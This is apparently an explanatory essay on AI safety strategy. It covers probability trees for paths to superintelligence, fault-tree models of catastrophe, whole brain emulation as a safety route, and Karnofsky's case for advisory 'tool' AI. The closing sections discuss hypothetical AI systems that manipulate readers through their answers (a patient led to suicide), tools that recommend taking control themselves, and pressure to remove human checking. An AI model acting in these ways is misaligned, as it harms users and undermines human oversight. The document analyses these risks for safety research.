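Muehlhauser also sketched a branch for an intervention he called a private push, in which somebody outside government who cares about safety invests at least $30 billion in emulation technology within 30 years. He thought there might be a small chance that this investor would reach emulation before any state did, copy some friendly AI researchers into computers, and have them solve the problem before anyone built an unfriendly AI. A reader noticed that he had mistakenly put the odds with the push and the odds without it at the same fork. The probabilities at a fork should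 add up to 1, but each of these sets adds up to 1 by itself. Drawing the push as a separate fork, with all five events on each side, fixes the error and lets someone deciding whether to pay for the push compare the two sides.

The published tree did not allow that comparison because it gave a value to only one outcome, doom, which counted as zero. One reader complained that the post explained how to use a tree but not how to find the probabilities. Muehlhauser thought a full version was too large a project to take on, and worried that so many made-up probabilities might not help much anyway.

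Another commenter thought the categories were wrong because they don't correspond to kinds of research. Ordinary AI work might produce a friendly AI, through some simple insight that only becomes visible when a system is nearly finished. An unfriendly AI might also come from a friendly AI project, and it would be a different sort of machine from one built by people who never thought about friendliness. A single figure of 0.52 for "unfriendly AI" combines both kinds. A donor choosing between projects needs to know how much each project would raise or lower that figure.

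A third critic doubted that the tree's probabilities could be estimated at all. A small team working in secret and in a hurry can only be so confident that its design is friendly. That limit matters a great deal for strategy, but the critic knew no way to calculate it other than making up a number. Muehlhauser replied that early recommendations could favour projects that also produce information, such as how hard friendly AI is. That seems a sensible way to use a bad probability tree, though it postpones the choice between paths.

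### What a given effort changes

Ranking the paths with the tree requires a value for each outcome and an estimate of how much a given effort would change the odds. The example below adds both. It keeps Muehlhauser's starting odds, but everything else in it is invented for illustration.

Let a good future count as 1 and everything else as 0. Emulation is not an ending, since copied people would still have to decide what AI to build, so let g be the chance that a world where emulation comes first ends well. The value of the future is then

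V = P(friendly AI first) + g × P(emulation first)

which at the starting odds is 0.01 + 0.07g. Now suppose a donor can pay either for direct work on friendly AI or for work on emulation, with these effects:

| What comes first | Starting odds | Shift from direct work | Shift from emulation work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friendly AI | 0.01 | +0.01 | 0 |
| Unfriendly AI | 0.52 | +0.02 | +0.03 |
| Emulation | 0.07 | −0.02 | +0.03 |
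| Doom | 0.35 | −0.01 | −0.05 |
| Other | 0.05 | 0 | −0.01 |

Each set of shifts adds up to zero, because making one event more likely to come first makes the others less likely to. Both projects make unfriendly AI more likely to come first. Direct work does this because some of it is dual-use, and emulation work does it because brain research also helps people build neuromorphic AI. Both projects make doom less likely to come first, since faster technology leaves less time for some other disaster.

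Direct work changes V by 0.01 − 0.02g, and emulation work changes it by 0.03g. The two are equal when g = 0.2, so direct work is better below that value and emulation work is better above it. If emulation has a 10% chance of ending well, direct work adds 0.008 and emulation work adds 0.003. If the chance is 50%, direct work adds nothing and emulation work adds 0.015. Above 50%, direct work does net harm even though it doubles the chance of friendly AI, because it makes emulation less likely to come first.

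The starting odds no longer appear in the comparison. Someone who looked only at the original tree would compare 0.01 with 0.07g and prefer emulation if g exceeded about 0.14. For g between 0.14 and 0.2, that is the wrong choice, because the donor's money does more good in the other branch even though emulation is more promising. So two people can agree on every number in Muehlhauser's tree and still back different paths if they disagree about what an extra year of research would change.

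The example also shows why the complaint about invented probabilities was serious. If direct work adds only 0.005 to the chance of friendly AI, and the other 0.005 goes to unfriendly AI, the ranking flips at g = 0.1. If it adds 0.02, with correspondingly less going to unfriendly AI, the ranking flips at g = 0.4. The ranking therefore depends on which case is true, and nobody in 2012 could have told them apart.

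### Outcomes worse than extinction

The comparison so far counts an unfriendly AI the same as any other disaster. A LessWrong discussion from the same period questioned this. It began with the worry that, while an unfriendly AI would probably do nothing worse than wipe humanity out, people who control emulated minds might do much worse things to them. Dai replied that a failed attempt at friendly AI might also be worse than extinction, and that people could only weigh such possibilities by intuition, which seemed extremely unreliable.

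Another participant argued more generally that few possible AI designs are friendly, so anyone who tries to build a friendly AI will probably end up with something close to one. The AIs that would cause fates worse than extinction are also close to friendly ones, because they too are concerned with people, but in the wrong way. Trying to build a friendly AI may therefore be more likely to produce one of these harmful AIs than building an AI without any thought of friendliness. A sceptic replied that nobody could say what similar designs would be like without a detailed idea of a successful one. One of the sceptic's examples was an AI that fills the universe with programs it wrongly believes to be conscious. Taken to the extreme, this would cause extinction but nothing worse, because nobody would be left to suffer.

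Brian Tomasik makes a fuller case on his website, Reducing Suffering. An AI designed to maximise paperclips has little reason to create anything people would sympathise with. But if an AI had a perfect description of human values, a single error could reverse the sign and make it minimise what it should maximise. The result would be worse the more accurate the description was. Tomasik calls this a toy example and notes that error-correcting memory or independent teams of programmers could guard against it. In a milder case, people ask for as many happy minds as possible, but the AI gets happiness slightly wrong and fills space with minds suffering from depression or anxiety.

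Small errors of this kind happen in ordinary life. In 2016 a staff member on Hillary Clinton's campaign meant to warn a colleague that an email was "illegitimate" but typed "legitimate", which helped hackers get into the campaign chairman's account and did more damage than gibberish would have.

Tomasik argues that the risk of a near miss first rises and then falls as people do more alignment research. It is close to zero if they do none, because nobody is aiming at human values, and zero if they do it perfectly. More research could therefore raise or lower the risk, depending on where the world is now on that curve. He does not conclude that near misses are worse overall than an AI indifferent to people. An indifferent AI might run simulations full of suffering creatures because they were useful to it, whereas a nearly aligned AI might have absorbed enough human values to avoid the worst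 cruelties.

In the example, these outcomes need negative values. Suppose direct work adds a probability of 0.005 of near misses, a quarter of the extra unfriendly AI it causes, and each near miss counts as −1, as bad as a friendly AI is good. Direct work then changes V by 0.005 − 0.02g, and the ranking flips at g = 0.1. If a near miss counts as −2, direct work never raises V, and emulation work is better at any g above zero. At −10, direct work lowers V by at least 0.04, so the donor would do better to keep the money than to fund direct work.

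But the same correction applies to emulation. If a world where emulation comes first has a 30% chance of ending well and a 10% chance of an outcome that counts as −1, it is worth 0.2, not 0.3. If that outcome counts as −4, the total falls to −0.1 and emulation work does harm. The near-miss argument therefore favours neither path without estimates of how likely the terrible outcomes are on each. It does give people who care most about preventing suffering a reason to rank the paths differently from people who care most about survival, even if they agree on all the probabilities.

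### Fault trees and influence diagrams

Five years after Muehlhauser's post, *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (Barrett and Baum, 2017) applied the reactor engineers' method to AI. A fault tree starts from an accident and works backwards to the combinations of events that could cause it. In this one, a catastrophe happens only if six conditions all hold, so preventing any one of them would prevent it. The conditions are that an AI can become superintelligent by improving itself, someone builds one that can start doing so, containment fails, people fail to make its goals safe, the AI doesn't make them safe itself, and nothing deters it.

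Muehlhauser treated emulation as a rival to unfriendly AI, but Barrett and Baum list it among the ways to build the first self-improving AI, since a copied person could do AI research and run on ever faster hardware. Their tree has separate branches for much of what the example above covers with the single letter g.

Barrett and Baum combined the fault tree with influence diagrams, which have arrows from decisions to the events they affect. An intervention that affects several events has a separate arrow to each, because its effect may differ from one to the next. Review boards, for example, have an arrow to each kind of AI project, since a board might stop a large neuromorphic project but do little about an AI that emerges from existing computer networks. These arrows can represent the shifts that the 2012 tree lacked. Encouraging safety research alone has 30 of them, and Barrett and Baum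 put no numbers on any.

They were also unsure how some of the branches fit together. They listed four kinds of safety measure that designers might build into an AI before it starts improving itself, including safe goals and goals that stay the same. They didn't know whether any one of the four would be enough or all four would be necessary, so they marked the junction "AND/OR?". If each measure independently has a 50% chance of failing, the chance of overall failure is about 6% when one success is enough and about 94% when all four must succeed. Better estimates for the separate measures would be little help without knowing which kind of junction it was.

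A companion chapter, *Risk Analysis and Risk Management for the Artificial Superintelligence Research and Development* (Barrett and Baum, 2017), discusses where the numbers could come from. Much of the tree has no data, so analysts have to ask experts, whose record of predicting AI is poor. Averaging the answers can also hide the reason for a disagreement. Suppose that in the emulation example, before the correction for near misses, one expert puts g at 0.05 and another at 0.35. The first should clearly prefer direct work and the second emulation work, but their average of 0.2 makes the two paths look equally good. Finding out why the experts differ would be more useful than averaging their answers.

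The *Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project* (2022) mapped the main hypotheses in the debate and the links between them, building on an earlier diagram of cruxes by Ben Cottier and Rohin Shah. Its software can take probabilities, but its stated hope was to improve discussion. Members of the project later built an interactive model from a six-step argument by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, and reported that two experts might well give 15% and 80% for the same step. A few reviewers rejected the division into six steps. Herrington's *We made a map of the doom debate* (2026) presents a tree in which users enter their own probabilities, see how sensitive the total is to each, and compare worldviews. These tools can show two people where they disagree, which is progress over trading conclusions, but there is little sign that they have brought the estimates closer together.

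Most of these models also assign fixed odds to what the rest of the world will do, although a large private push might well provoke a rival. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) replaces the odds with a game between two countries, each of which can race to superintelligence or pause. Their best choice depends on the gap between them and on how bad a catastrophe would be compared with losing the race. If catastrophe is bad enough, both do better to pause. As with near misses, changing the values given to the bad outcomes can reverse the choice even if the probabilities stay the same.

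In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, the economist Li Gan (2026) models the effect of effort directly and asks whether a regulator can promise to limit both the monthly risk of catastrophe and the delay. In Gan's main scenario, the final AI system would be about 57 times too dangerous without safety research, so researchers have to halve the danger almost six times. If each halving takes 2.9 months with all of a company's computers on safety work, they need at least 17.2 months. The company has 30 months, 18 for development at full speed and 12 more before a rival catches up. The research needs 57% of that time, so if safety research is less than 57% as productive as the scenario assumes, no policy can keep both promises.

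Nobody has measured that productivity. Gan fitted it to the judgements of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, which put the risk of catastrophe at 75% if development goes ahead at full speed.

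## Copying human brains first

In his probability tree, Muehlhauser judged whole brain emulation more likely than friendly AI to come first. Emulation appeals to people who doubt that anyone can specify human values for a machine, because a copied person would already have them. A copied adult could also start work at once, whereas an enhanced child would take two decades to grow up. The plan depends on whether people can copy a brain before they build advanced AI some other way, and on what else the research makes possible in the meantime.

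### From a brain to a program

Anders Sandberg and Bostrom wrote a technical roadmap for emulation in 2008. With present methods the work would go roughly like this:

1. Scan. Technicians preserve a dead brain chemically, cut it into very thin slices and photograph them under microscopes. This destroys the brain.
2. Reconstruct. Software follows each neuron from slice to slice and finds the synapses, the junctions where neurons pass signals to each other. People correct its mistakes. The result is a wiring map, or connectome.
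3. Model. Researchers add equations for how each neuron responds to its inputs and how each synapse changes with use. The wiring map doesn't supply these, so they have to come from recordings of living brains and experiments on cells.
4. Run. A computer advances the equations in tiny steps of time, while a simulated body and surroundings provide something to see, hear and act on.

A program can resemble a person without being an emulation. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) gives the example of a language model trained on somebody's diary. It might write just like the diarist, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it would probably make one up. An emulation would either have the memory or report that it didn't, because it produces its answers through the same internal causes as the original brain. The safety argument depends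 on this stricter kind of copy, since people would rely on it in situations where nobody has seen the original person act.

### Salamon and Shulman's case

Anna Salamon presented the argument for emulation in a talk based on joint work with Carl Shulman (*Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*). AGI (artificial general intelligence) is AI that matches people across most kinds of thinking.

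Salamon did not think it would be safe to stop at emulation. If human researchers can design AGI, copied researchers can design it faster. Their owners could duplicate them across all the available hardware, or save a worker at peak productivity and restart from that point every day. A clan of copies of one person might take over. Competition could also erode human values if employers learned to engineer job skills without the rest of the personality. A world with emulations would therefore lead either to AGI or to a permanent end to research, and she asked whether going through such a world improves the odds of a good outcome.

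Salamon thought it probably does, mainly because emulations are a "relatively known quantity". It is hard to prepare for an AI when nobody knows its design, but copied people would behave much like people, so many of the safety measures could be worked out in advance. Some could be stricter than anything possible with ordinary staff. An organisation could restart the same person from the same saved state, test their reactions repeatedly, and give them a narrow role where their behaviour is predictable. She compared this to a panopticon, a prison designed for constant observation, and accepted that moral objections might rule it out.

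Her other main argument was that emulation could allow more time for safety work. The United States built a nuclear bomb about four years before any other country. Suppose the leader in an AI race had a similar lead, reached emulation first, and had enough hardware to run its emulations at a thousand times human speed. Four calendar years would then give the emulations 4,000 subjective years to design safety measures.

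Running emulations faster would speed up their thinking but not their experiments. The computers running the tests would not speed up with them, so a week-long test of an AI system would feel like 19 years to an emulation running a thousand times faster than a person. Safety research that needs many trial runs would therefore gain far less than mathematics or philosophy. Salamon counted the computers' relative slowness as an advantage, because emulations could watch the AI programs they were testing more closely. Yudkowsky has a joke law that the minimum IQ needed to destroy the world drops by one point every 18 months as computers improve. The law would stop applying to emulations, because they too would speed up as hardware improved.

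Salamon was least certain whether anyone could make emulation come first. Emulation needs hardware, brain imaging, and computational neuroscience to interpret the images. Hardware is hard to influence, but donors could fund the neuroscience, which she thought was the most likely bottleneck. Progress in all three would also speed up neuromorphic AI, which is modelled only loosely on the brain, and she didn't know whether emulation or neuromorphic AI would gain more. She also mentioned the reverse order, in which a partly controlled AI helps people make emulations, and the emulations then build a more advanced AI.

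### Breeding copies for intelligence

Once a mind is stored as a computer file, people can change it without understanding it. They could make many slightly altered copies of an emulation, keep those that score best on intelligence tests, and repeat. A LessWrong writer thought this could set off an intelligence explosion, and that using this method carelessly would probably produce an unfriendly AI, because selecting for test scores does nothing to preserve kindness or honesty.

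The people involved might make matters worse, because they seem unlikely to be especially careful about preserving their values. Early scanning would kill the volunteer or at least be very risky, so the first emulations would tend to be people who accept large risks. Most random changes to a brain do damage, so anyone who bred copies of themselves would have to tolerate creating many broken minds.

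The writer suggested leaving long gaps between rounds of breeding, so that the improved copies could work out how to prevent further drift. Another option was to stop after a few rounds and have modestly smarter copies work on friendly AI. Both require restraint from everyone who has the technology, which is an argument for regulating it heavily or leaving it to a monopoly. The speed of breeding is also limited because a mind takes some time to show how capable it is. Breeding would therefore look slow to ordinary emulations running at the same speed, and they could monitor it. The writer still thought developing emulations first was probably safer than developing AI first.

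### Bostrom's assessment

Bostrom examined the case in *Superintelligence* (2014). He considered three supposed benefits and raised objections to them. *Superintelligence 27*, a reading-group guide to the chapter, summarises both.

One claimed benefit of copying brains first was that people understand how emulations would perform. That holds for faithful copies, but much less for modified ones, and designers can aim to make an AI understandable. Another was that emulations would inherit human values. Bostrom replied that copying a person's values may require a more exact emulation than copying their ability to do a job, so useful emulations might arrive before trustworthy ones. He also doubted that human nature is a good template, given how people often behave. The last claimed benefit was a slower takeoff, meaning a less abrupt growth in capability. Bostrom thought it unclear why emulation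 would have this effect. A slower takeoff would give people more time to respond, but it would also make several powers more likely to end up competing, which he thought bad.

He also gave weight to the spillover into neuromorphic AI, which somebody who sets out to make emulation come first may get instead.

Even if an emulation project succeeded, a second transition would follow, from emulations to AI. Bostrom saw several reasons this step might be safer with emulations in charge. They would already be fast and numerous, so the new AI would have less of an advantage over them. Its makers might be more intelligent than today's researchers. The group that led in emulation might also have a longer lead over its rivals, and so could develop AI without much disturbance. But humanity would have to survive two dangerous transitions when it might have faced only one.

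A short formula shows what that trade requires. Let *a* be the chance of disaster if ordinary people go straight to AI, *e* the chance of disaster in the move to emulations, and *b* the chance of disaster when emulations later move to AI. Emulation first is safer if

(1 − e) × (1 − b) > 1 − a

Suppose, with invented numbers, that going straight to AI carries a 50% risk of catastrophe and developing emulations carries a 20% risk. Emulation first is then safer if the later step to AI, once emulation has gone well, carries a risk below 37.5%. If going straight to AI carries only a 15% risk, emulation first is more dangerous however safe the later step is, because the emulation step alone carries a higher risk. This is why pessimists about AI safety have more reason to want emulations.

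Spillover into neuromorphic AI changes the result again. Suppose b is 25%, so the chance of survival is 60% by the emulation route and 50% by going straight to AI, but only 30% if neuromorphic AI comes first. If a push for emulation has more than a one-in-three chance of ending in neuromorphic AI, and otherwise ends in emulation, it lowers the chance of survival, even though emulation itself would have raised it.

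Bostrom concluded that emulation would probably reduce the risk of the first transition, but that the total across both was unclear. On his account, promoting emulation makes more sense for someone who

- doubts that people will solve the problem of controlling AI by themselves;
- worries less about neuromorphic AI, a second transition and competition among several powers;
- expects emulation and AI to arrive at about the same time;
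- wants superintelligence neither very early nor very late.

The expectation about timing has become the hardest of these to defend, because pushing one technology can't make it arrive first if the other is decades ahead.

### Eth's argument about measurement

Eth (2017), in *The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence*, considered Bostrom's worry about two transitions and favored emulation. Eth thought the first transition looked fairly safe because the world already held seven billion minds of human ability and none had taken over, psychologists know something about screening people for antisocial traits, and brains tolerate small errors. For the second transition, Eth expected people to choose unusually intelligent and ethical candidates for copying. Eth argued that if such a team, thinking much faster than ordinary people, could not make AI safe, ordinary people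 would be even less likely to.

Emulations might not be selected for their ethics for long. Eth also discussed Robin Hanson's book *The Age of Em*, which describes an economy where emulations do nearly all the work and employers copy the most profitable ones. Hanson expected these workers to be more careful and law-abiding than most people today, which would help. But their world would be fiercely competitive, and firms racing to build AI might treat safeguards as optional.

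Eth accepted that neuromorphic AI was the most dangerous of the three, because it would be as messy as a brain but lack human compassion. As AI becomes more like a brain, its expected safety first falls, then rises sharply near an exact copy. Researchers working towards emulation would therefore reach the most dangerous kind of AI first, unless something helped exact copying more than loose imitation.

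Eth's candidate was the nanoscale neural probe, a device that doesn't exist yet and would measure chemical and electrical activity inside the synapses of a living brain. Eth argued that emulation needs this detail because much of the brain's processing happens within cells and can't be seen in slices of dead brain. Builders of neuromorphic AI can fill the gaps with other algorithms, so better probes should speed up emulation more than neuromorphic AI. Better probes would also speed up neuromorphic AI relative to de novo AI, which is designed or trained from scratch. Eth thought this second effect mattered less, because emulation and neuromorphic AI were likely to arrive close together, so a small speedup could change which came first.

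That last step is doubtful, because if emulation needs much more detail than neuromorphic AI does, the gap between them may be large, and probes might bring the dangerous technology forward without bringing emulation close behind it. Sandberg and Bostrom also disagreed that probes were needed, and thought that automated slicing combined with laboratory experiments on neurons might be enough. The LessWrong writer on breeding guessed that better brain scanning was safer to fund than better models of neurons. A commenter there objected that scans are useful training data for AI long before anyone has a whole brain, and asked what else people would do with such expensive data for decades.

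### What researchers can emulate now

Wiring maps have improved fastest. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, the cost of reconstructing one neuron fell from about $16,500 in the original map of the roundworm *C. elegans* to roughly $100 in recent work on zebrafish larvae. Researchers have complete maps of the worm and the adult fruit fly's brain. In the mouse, they have densely reconstructed a cubic millimetre of visual cortex containing about 120,000 neurons. The largest human sample is about the same size, less than a millionth of the brain, and people have fully checked only 104 of its roughly 16,000 cells.

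Mice may be next. A 2023 Wellcome Trust report put the cost of imaging a whole mouse brain at $200–300 million, and of human proofreading at another $7–21 billion. In the Asimov Press essay *Building Brains on a Computer*, Schons, a physician who co-wrote the 2025 report, says this forecast made emulation seem absurd to him at the time. He now thinks about five years and $100 million could be enough. Laboratories can label neurons in different colours, leave most of the proofreading to AI, and swell brain tissue to 20 times its size so that the connections are visible under ordinary light microscopes.

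Recording what neurons do is harder. Nobody has recorded more than 90% of an animal's neurons at once with single-cell detail. The nearest attempts cover about 80% of a larval zebrafish's brain and half of a worm's neurons, usually too slowly to catch individual signals. Physical limits may prevent such recordings in mammals for a long time. Zanichelli and colleagues therefore want to use small animals to learn how to predict a neuron's behaviour from its structure and chemistry, and then apply what they learn to larger brains.

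Work on fruit flies shows how much a model can reproduce from a brain's wiring alone. In 2024, a group at Berkeley gave simulated sugar signals to the taste neurons of a model with the fly's full wiring, and the resulting activity matched recordings from real flies reasonably well. In 2026, the company Eon Systems connected a model of this kind to a simulated body. Futurism's *Researchers Upload Fly's Brain to Matrix, Let It Control Virtual Body* describes a video in which the body rubs its front feet together and drinks from a bowl. By September, programmers had put versions of the fly's nervous system into Minecraft, Doom and trading bots. *The Fruit Fly Brain That Woke Up in Minecraft* (Pinheiro, 2026) cautions that this isn't mind uploading.

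Sceptics point out that there is still no convincing digital version of the worm *C. elegans*, although its wiring has been public since 1986. Schons raises this complaint near the beginning of *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models*. Researchers at Fudan University made the largest human-scale attempt in 2024, running 86 billion simplified neurons on 14,000 graphics chips, but only at 1/120 of real speed and for about five minutes of simulated time. They estimated the wiring from a brain scan of one of the team, which was far too coarse to show individual cells, and gave each neuron only a fifth to a tenth of its real number of connections.

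Schons guesses that the first human emulation will come in the late 2040s and cost tens of billions of dollars, but he adds that it could take 20 to 50 years longer. He began this research mainly hoping to make AI safer, but he is less certain of that motive now because AI is developing so fast.

### The case that emulation will come too late

The 2026 memo *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* uses the 2025 report to argue that emulation is a poor bet for AI safety. Its author expects AGI within 20 years and probably within five to ten, a timeline that barely overlaps with the forecasts for emulation.

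More capable AI would help with emulation, but cells take time to grow. If AGI arrived tomorrow, researchers would still need three to twelve months to learn how neurons change with experience, since each batch of laboratory neurons takes one to three months to mature. They would then spend two to four months testing the method on mice and another two to four scanning a human brain. The memo puts the total at about six months if nearly everything goes right, and more realistically at over a year.

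The main uncertainty is the rules by which neurons change. Most existing models leave out long-term learning, so they might behave plausibly for seconds or minutes but couldn't form a new memory. Small errors in the rules also seem to matter. Antidepressants alter people's emotional reactions and sleep loss damages memory, so an emulation with slightly wrong rules might resemble the original person after long use of a drug. This is a serious problem for Salamon's argument from known values, because people would want the copy to keep its character through years of unusual work, and long-term change is the aspect of the brain that researchers understand least.

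The first emulations would also be expensive. Each would need the equivalent of 10,000 to 40,000 H100s, Nvidia chips that many AI companies have used for training. The main constraint is memory, because the program has to keep the state of some 170 trillion synapses available at all times. The lower figure depends on shortcuts, such as deleting weak synapses, that nobody has validated for this purpose. With 20,000 chips, one emulation would cost about $40,000 an hour. Its top speed would be about five times that of a human, because all the chips have to finish each tenth of a millisecond of simulated time before any can start the next.

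At that speed, Salamon's four-year lead gives 20 subjective years rather than 4,000. Running one emulation throughout would cost about $1.4 billion, and a team of a hundred would need two million chips. Later hardware could do better. Researchers might also train a smaller network to imitate an emulation, but the memo's author doubts it would stay faithful to the person for months or years.

The author also questions whether a copied person would be more trustworthy than an AI. Developers can examine a language model's internal states and will have put far more effort into testing it. Even a perfect copy of a decent person might not stay decent in such strange circumstances. This is a fair challenge to the idea that emulations would automatically have human values, though it assumes that alignment research on ordinary AI goes fairly well. If that research goes badly, a person with a known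 history could still be the safer choice.

The author thinks emulation could matter in one remaining scenario, in which governments recognise the danger and halt AI development long enough for somebody to finish an emulation and use it. They give a 10% chance that emulations would be useful in principle and a 10% chance that politics would then allow such a halt. Spending $100 million before AGI might bring emulation forward by about nine days, with a 0.3% chance that those days decide whether it succeeds before the halt collapses. If success then lowers existential risk by ten percentage points, the spending would reduce that risk by about three in a million.

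### Partial emulations

*A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*, a LessWrong post, takes a much more favorable view of emulation itself. Its author thinks a true human emulation could improve its own mind and might then protect humanity from unfriendly AI, which would be worth the considerable risk. The author still objects to the research because nobody can make a true emulation without first making partial ones.

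A partial emulation reproduces some part of what makes human brains powerful. It might accurately model how one neuron changes over days or how a patch of cortex learns, and it need not look or talk like a person. A project whose partial emulations aren't powerful still has a long way to go. Once they are powerful, AI developers will want them and are better placed than brain researchers to turn them into products. The project therefore does more harm as it advances, and becomes beneficial only if it succeeds completely. The author expects most projects to stall partway.

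The post's author considers several ways around this and finds them wanting:

- Keep the work secret until it is finished. The project would be too large and take too many years for that.
- Copy the brain without understanding it. In practice researchers would have to build and test models of small pieces, and a tool that copies a whole brain can copy a piece of one.
- Leave out long-term learning. The result would be a person who stays coherent for about a minute, which is hardly more useful than a language model.
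- Use machine learning to fill the gaps in the data. This makes the system more capable without making it more human, so it weakens the reason for trusting it.

The last point matters for the plan in the 2025 report because researchers who can't record a whole human brain will have to infer much of what its neurons do. Demand for such results already exists. The author mentions Flourish, a company with reported funding of $500 million, where one neuroscientist speaks of discovering the brain's "core algorithm".

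In the discussion of *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*, a supporter of brain mapping accepted the main argument but defended wiring maps. The supporter argued that the dangerous discovery would be the fairly uniform learning algorithm the cortex runs, which small laboratories can already study in small samples. A whole-brain map would add more to the study of innate drives, such as loneliness and compassion, which come from a few thousand distinct groups of cells elsewhere in the brain. Scientists characterise only about ten of these groups a year. Understanding how they work might show how to give an AI humane motives, and would do little to make it more capable. The post's author was unsure about a project limited to mapping but distrusted the trade-off, because many people had wrongly promised a lot of safety in exchange for a little acceleration. The supporter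 also thought it very unlikely that anyone could stop basic research for long, whereas the author thought treaties and social stigma could slow it considerably.

### The day's acceleration

The memo and the post both imply that a donor should not fund emulation today, and both say a human emulation is unlikely to arrive before AGI. They differ on how valuable a finished emulation would be and how much emulation research speeds up AI.

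The memo estimates that $100 million of emulation research would bring AGI forward by about a day. Neuroscience accounts for perhaps 3% of AI progress, and $100 million is about 7% of what the world spends each year on the relevant kind of neuroscience. Multiplying these percentages gives 0.2% of a year, or 0.8 days. Most of the ideas behind modern AI owe little to brain research, which supports the low 3% figure.

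The post's author accepts that AI research has drawn little from the brain so far, and attributes this to how little neuroscientists have understood. The historical record fits both views. The sharper disagreement is over the 7%, which treats emulation research as typical neuroscience. On the post's argument, it is unusually dangerous because it aims at the mechanisms that produce intelligence. If spending $100 million had a 1% chance of revealing how the cortex learns, and that discovery would bring AGI five years closer, the expected acceleration would be 18 days. With a 10% chance, it would be six months.

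Even the memo's own figures tend to support the post's conclusion. Its author calls speeding up AGI by a day negligible, but the benefit of the funding is a risk reduction of only three in a million. If delaying AGI by a year would lower existential risk by more than about a tenth of a percentage point, bringing it a day closer does more harm than the funding does good. Anyone who thinks safety research needs more time should believe that a year's delay would reduce the risk by at least that much.

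Experiments could narrow both disagreements. To test whether character survives copying, researchers could train a mouse, scan its brain, and see whether the emulation keeps the animal's habits and goes on learning as its littermates do. If the emulation's behavior drifted within minutes, the argument from known values would be much weaker. To test the spillover, they could build AI systems with learning rules taken from brains and compare them with ordinary systems that use the same computing power. Repeated failures would support the memo's estimate, while a large success would support the post but would also be the harm its author wants to prevent. Work on worms and flies would be a less dangerous way to see whether researchers find useful learning rules well before they produce a faithful emulation. The results would be weaker evidence about people, because neither animal has a cortex.

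## Building AI that advises and does not act

Enhancing people and copying brains both look slow, and someone would still have to build an AI afterward. A quicker approach is to build the AI now but have it only give advice. Proponents argue that an AI that never acts needs no goals, so nobody has to work out how to make its goals friendly.

### The map program

In 2012, Holden Karnofsky made the best-known case for building AI that advises and does not act. He was co-executive director of GiveWell, an organisation that evaluates charities, and people kept asking GiveWell to assess the Singularity Institute. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Karnofsky (2012) declined to recommend it, partly because he thought its plan made a catastrophe more likely. Even if the institute believed it had an airtight argument that its AI was friendly, and 100 of the world's best-qualified people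 checked that argument, he put the chance of disaster above 90%. He reasoned that complicated plans usually fail without feedback, and that switching on a superintelligence would be the first real test of this one.

He preferred what he called a tool, and his example was Google Maps. It scores possible routes by distance and likely traffic and displays the best one. A driver who dislikes the route can change the settings or ignore it. The program isn't pursuing any outcome, so it has no reason to trick the driver.

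Karnofsky described a tool and an agent as programs that both start by calculating which action would score highest on some measure, given the data they have. The agent then carries out the action, while the tool displays it, along with its likely effects and the alternatives. Anyone who can write the agent can therefore write the tool by replacing the last step. He distinguished the tool from the "oracle" that the institute had discussed, which was usually an AI with its own goals that people confine and ask questions.

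He had also heard several objections:

- An AI that improves itself will become an agent. Karnofsky replied that a tool could go through a fixed number of rounds of improvement and then stop, leaving a better tool.
- A tool has to gather data, which is a kind of action. He replied that it could work from the data it had and recommend what people should collect next.
- Somebody will launch an agent anyway, to get ahead of rivals. He accepted that this might happen, but thought anyone so reckless would also ignore the theory of friendliness, because using it would slow them down. The remedy was security measures to stop people launching unsafe agents.

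### Yudkowsky's reply

Yudkowsky replied about a month later that most of the difficulty lies in the first step, which Karnofsky's tools and agents share. Finding a good route is an easy search, but solving a Rubik's Cube in the fewest moves is harder. Researchers took 15 years to prove that some positions need at least 20 moves, and another 15 to find a program that solves any position in 20. A tool that could beat people at problems like this would have to do original computer science and write its own code. It would also need a model of the world, some grasp of what the user wants, and a way to find good plans without trying them all. Yudkowsky thought making these parts work safely would take mostly the same specialists as building a friendly agent.

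He also objected to the last step. If someone asks a chess computer why it recommends a move, the full answer is a tree of billions of positions. If a tool recommends a DNA sequence and predicts that the resulting protein will cure cancer, nobody can confirm by reading the sequence that the protein will fold as predicted. The designers might then require answers that people can understand, but the program would then have to choose its explanations by their effect on the reader. In one example from the discussion, a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The program answers that death is certain and near, and the patient commits suicide, which gets rid of the disease at no cost.

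This example only works if the program scores its answers by what happens after somebody reads them. Karnofsky's map program scores routes and then prints the best one, so the example doesn't apply to it. But a map can show a whole route, while a plan with a million steps can't fit on a screen. Some of the plan has to be left out, and it is hard to write a rule for choosing what to omit without referring to what the reader will believe or do.

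Some answers are also much easier to check than others. People can verify a proof line by line, or try a drug on cells before giving it to anyone, but they can't fully test a plan for reorganising a country's economy without carrying it out. So a tool's safety depends a good deal on what people ask it.

*Tools want to become agents*, a short LessWrong post, describes another difficulty, one that can arise without any trickery. When someone asks a tool AI for the best plan within their resources, those resources include the tool itself. The post concludes that, because the tool is fast and clever, the best plan may well be to let it run things.

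### Why agents might win anyway

Even a perfectly safe tool is little help if everybody replaces it with an agent. Gwern argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that people will make this switch, partly because humans are slow. If people account for a share *h* of the time a process takes, even an infinitely fast AI can speed up the whole process by at most a factor of 1/*h*, so a trading firm whose staff take up half the time of each decision can at most double its speed. The pressure to remove people also grows as the AI improves. Suppose a job takes ten hours, including one hour of human checking, and an AI cuts the other nine hours to six minutes. The checking now takes 91% of the time, and dropping it would make the job 11 times as fast.

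The people an AI advises may also stop contributing anything useful. In "advanced chess", where people play with the help of computers, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves themselves and used the machine to catch blunders. Later, players mostly picked among moves the machine suggested. By about 2007, human errors, including clicks on the wrong square, increasingly decided games.

Gwern also argues that agents will be more intelligent. A system that can act can choose which data to learn from, which experiment to run next and how long to think. A short proof adds that the best agent must be at least as good as the best tool, because an agent can always decide to do nothing but talk. The proof assumes that training teaches the agent when to hold back. It also counts only performance, so an agent that is slightly better on average but occasionally disastrous would still rank higher.

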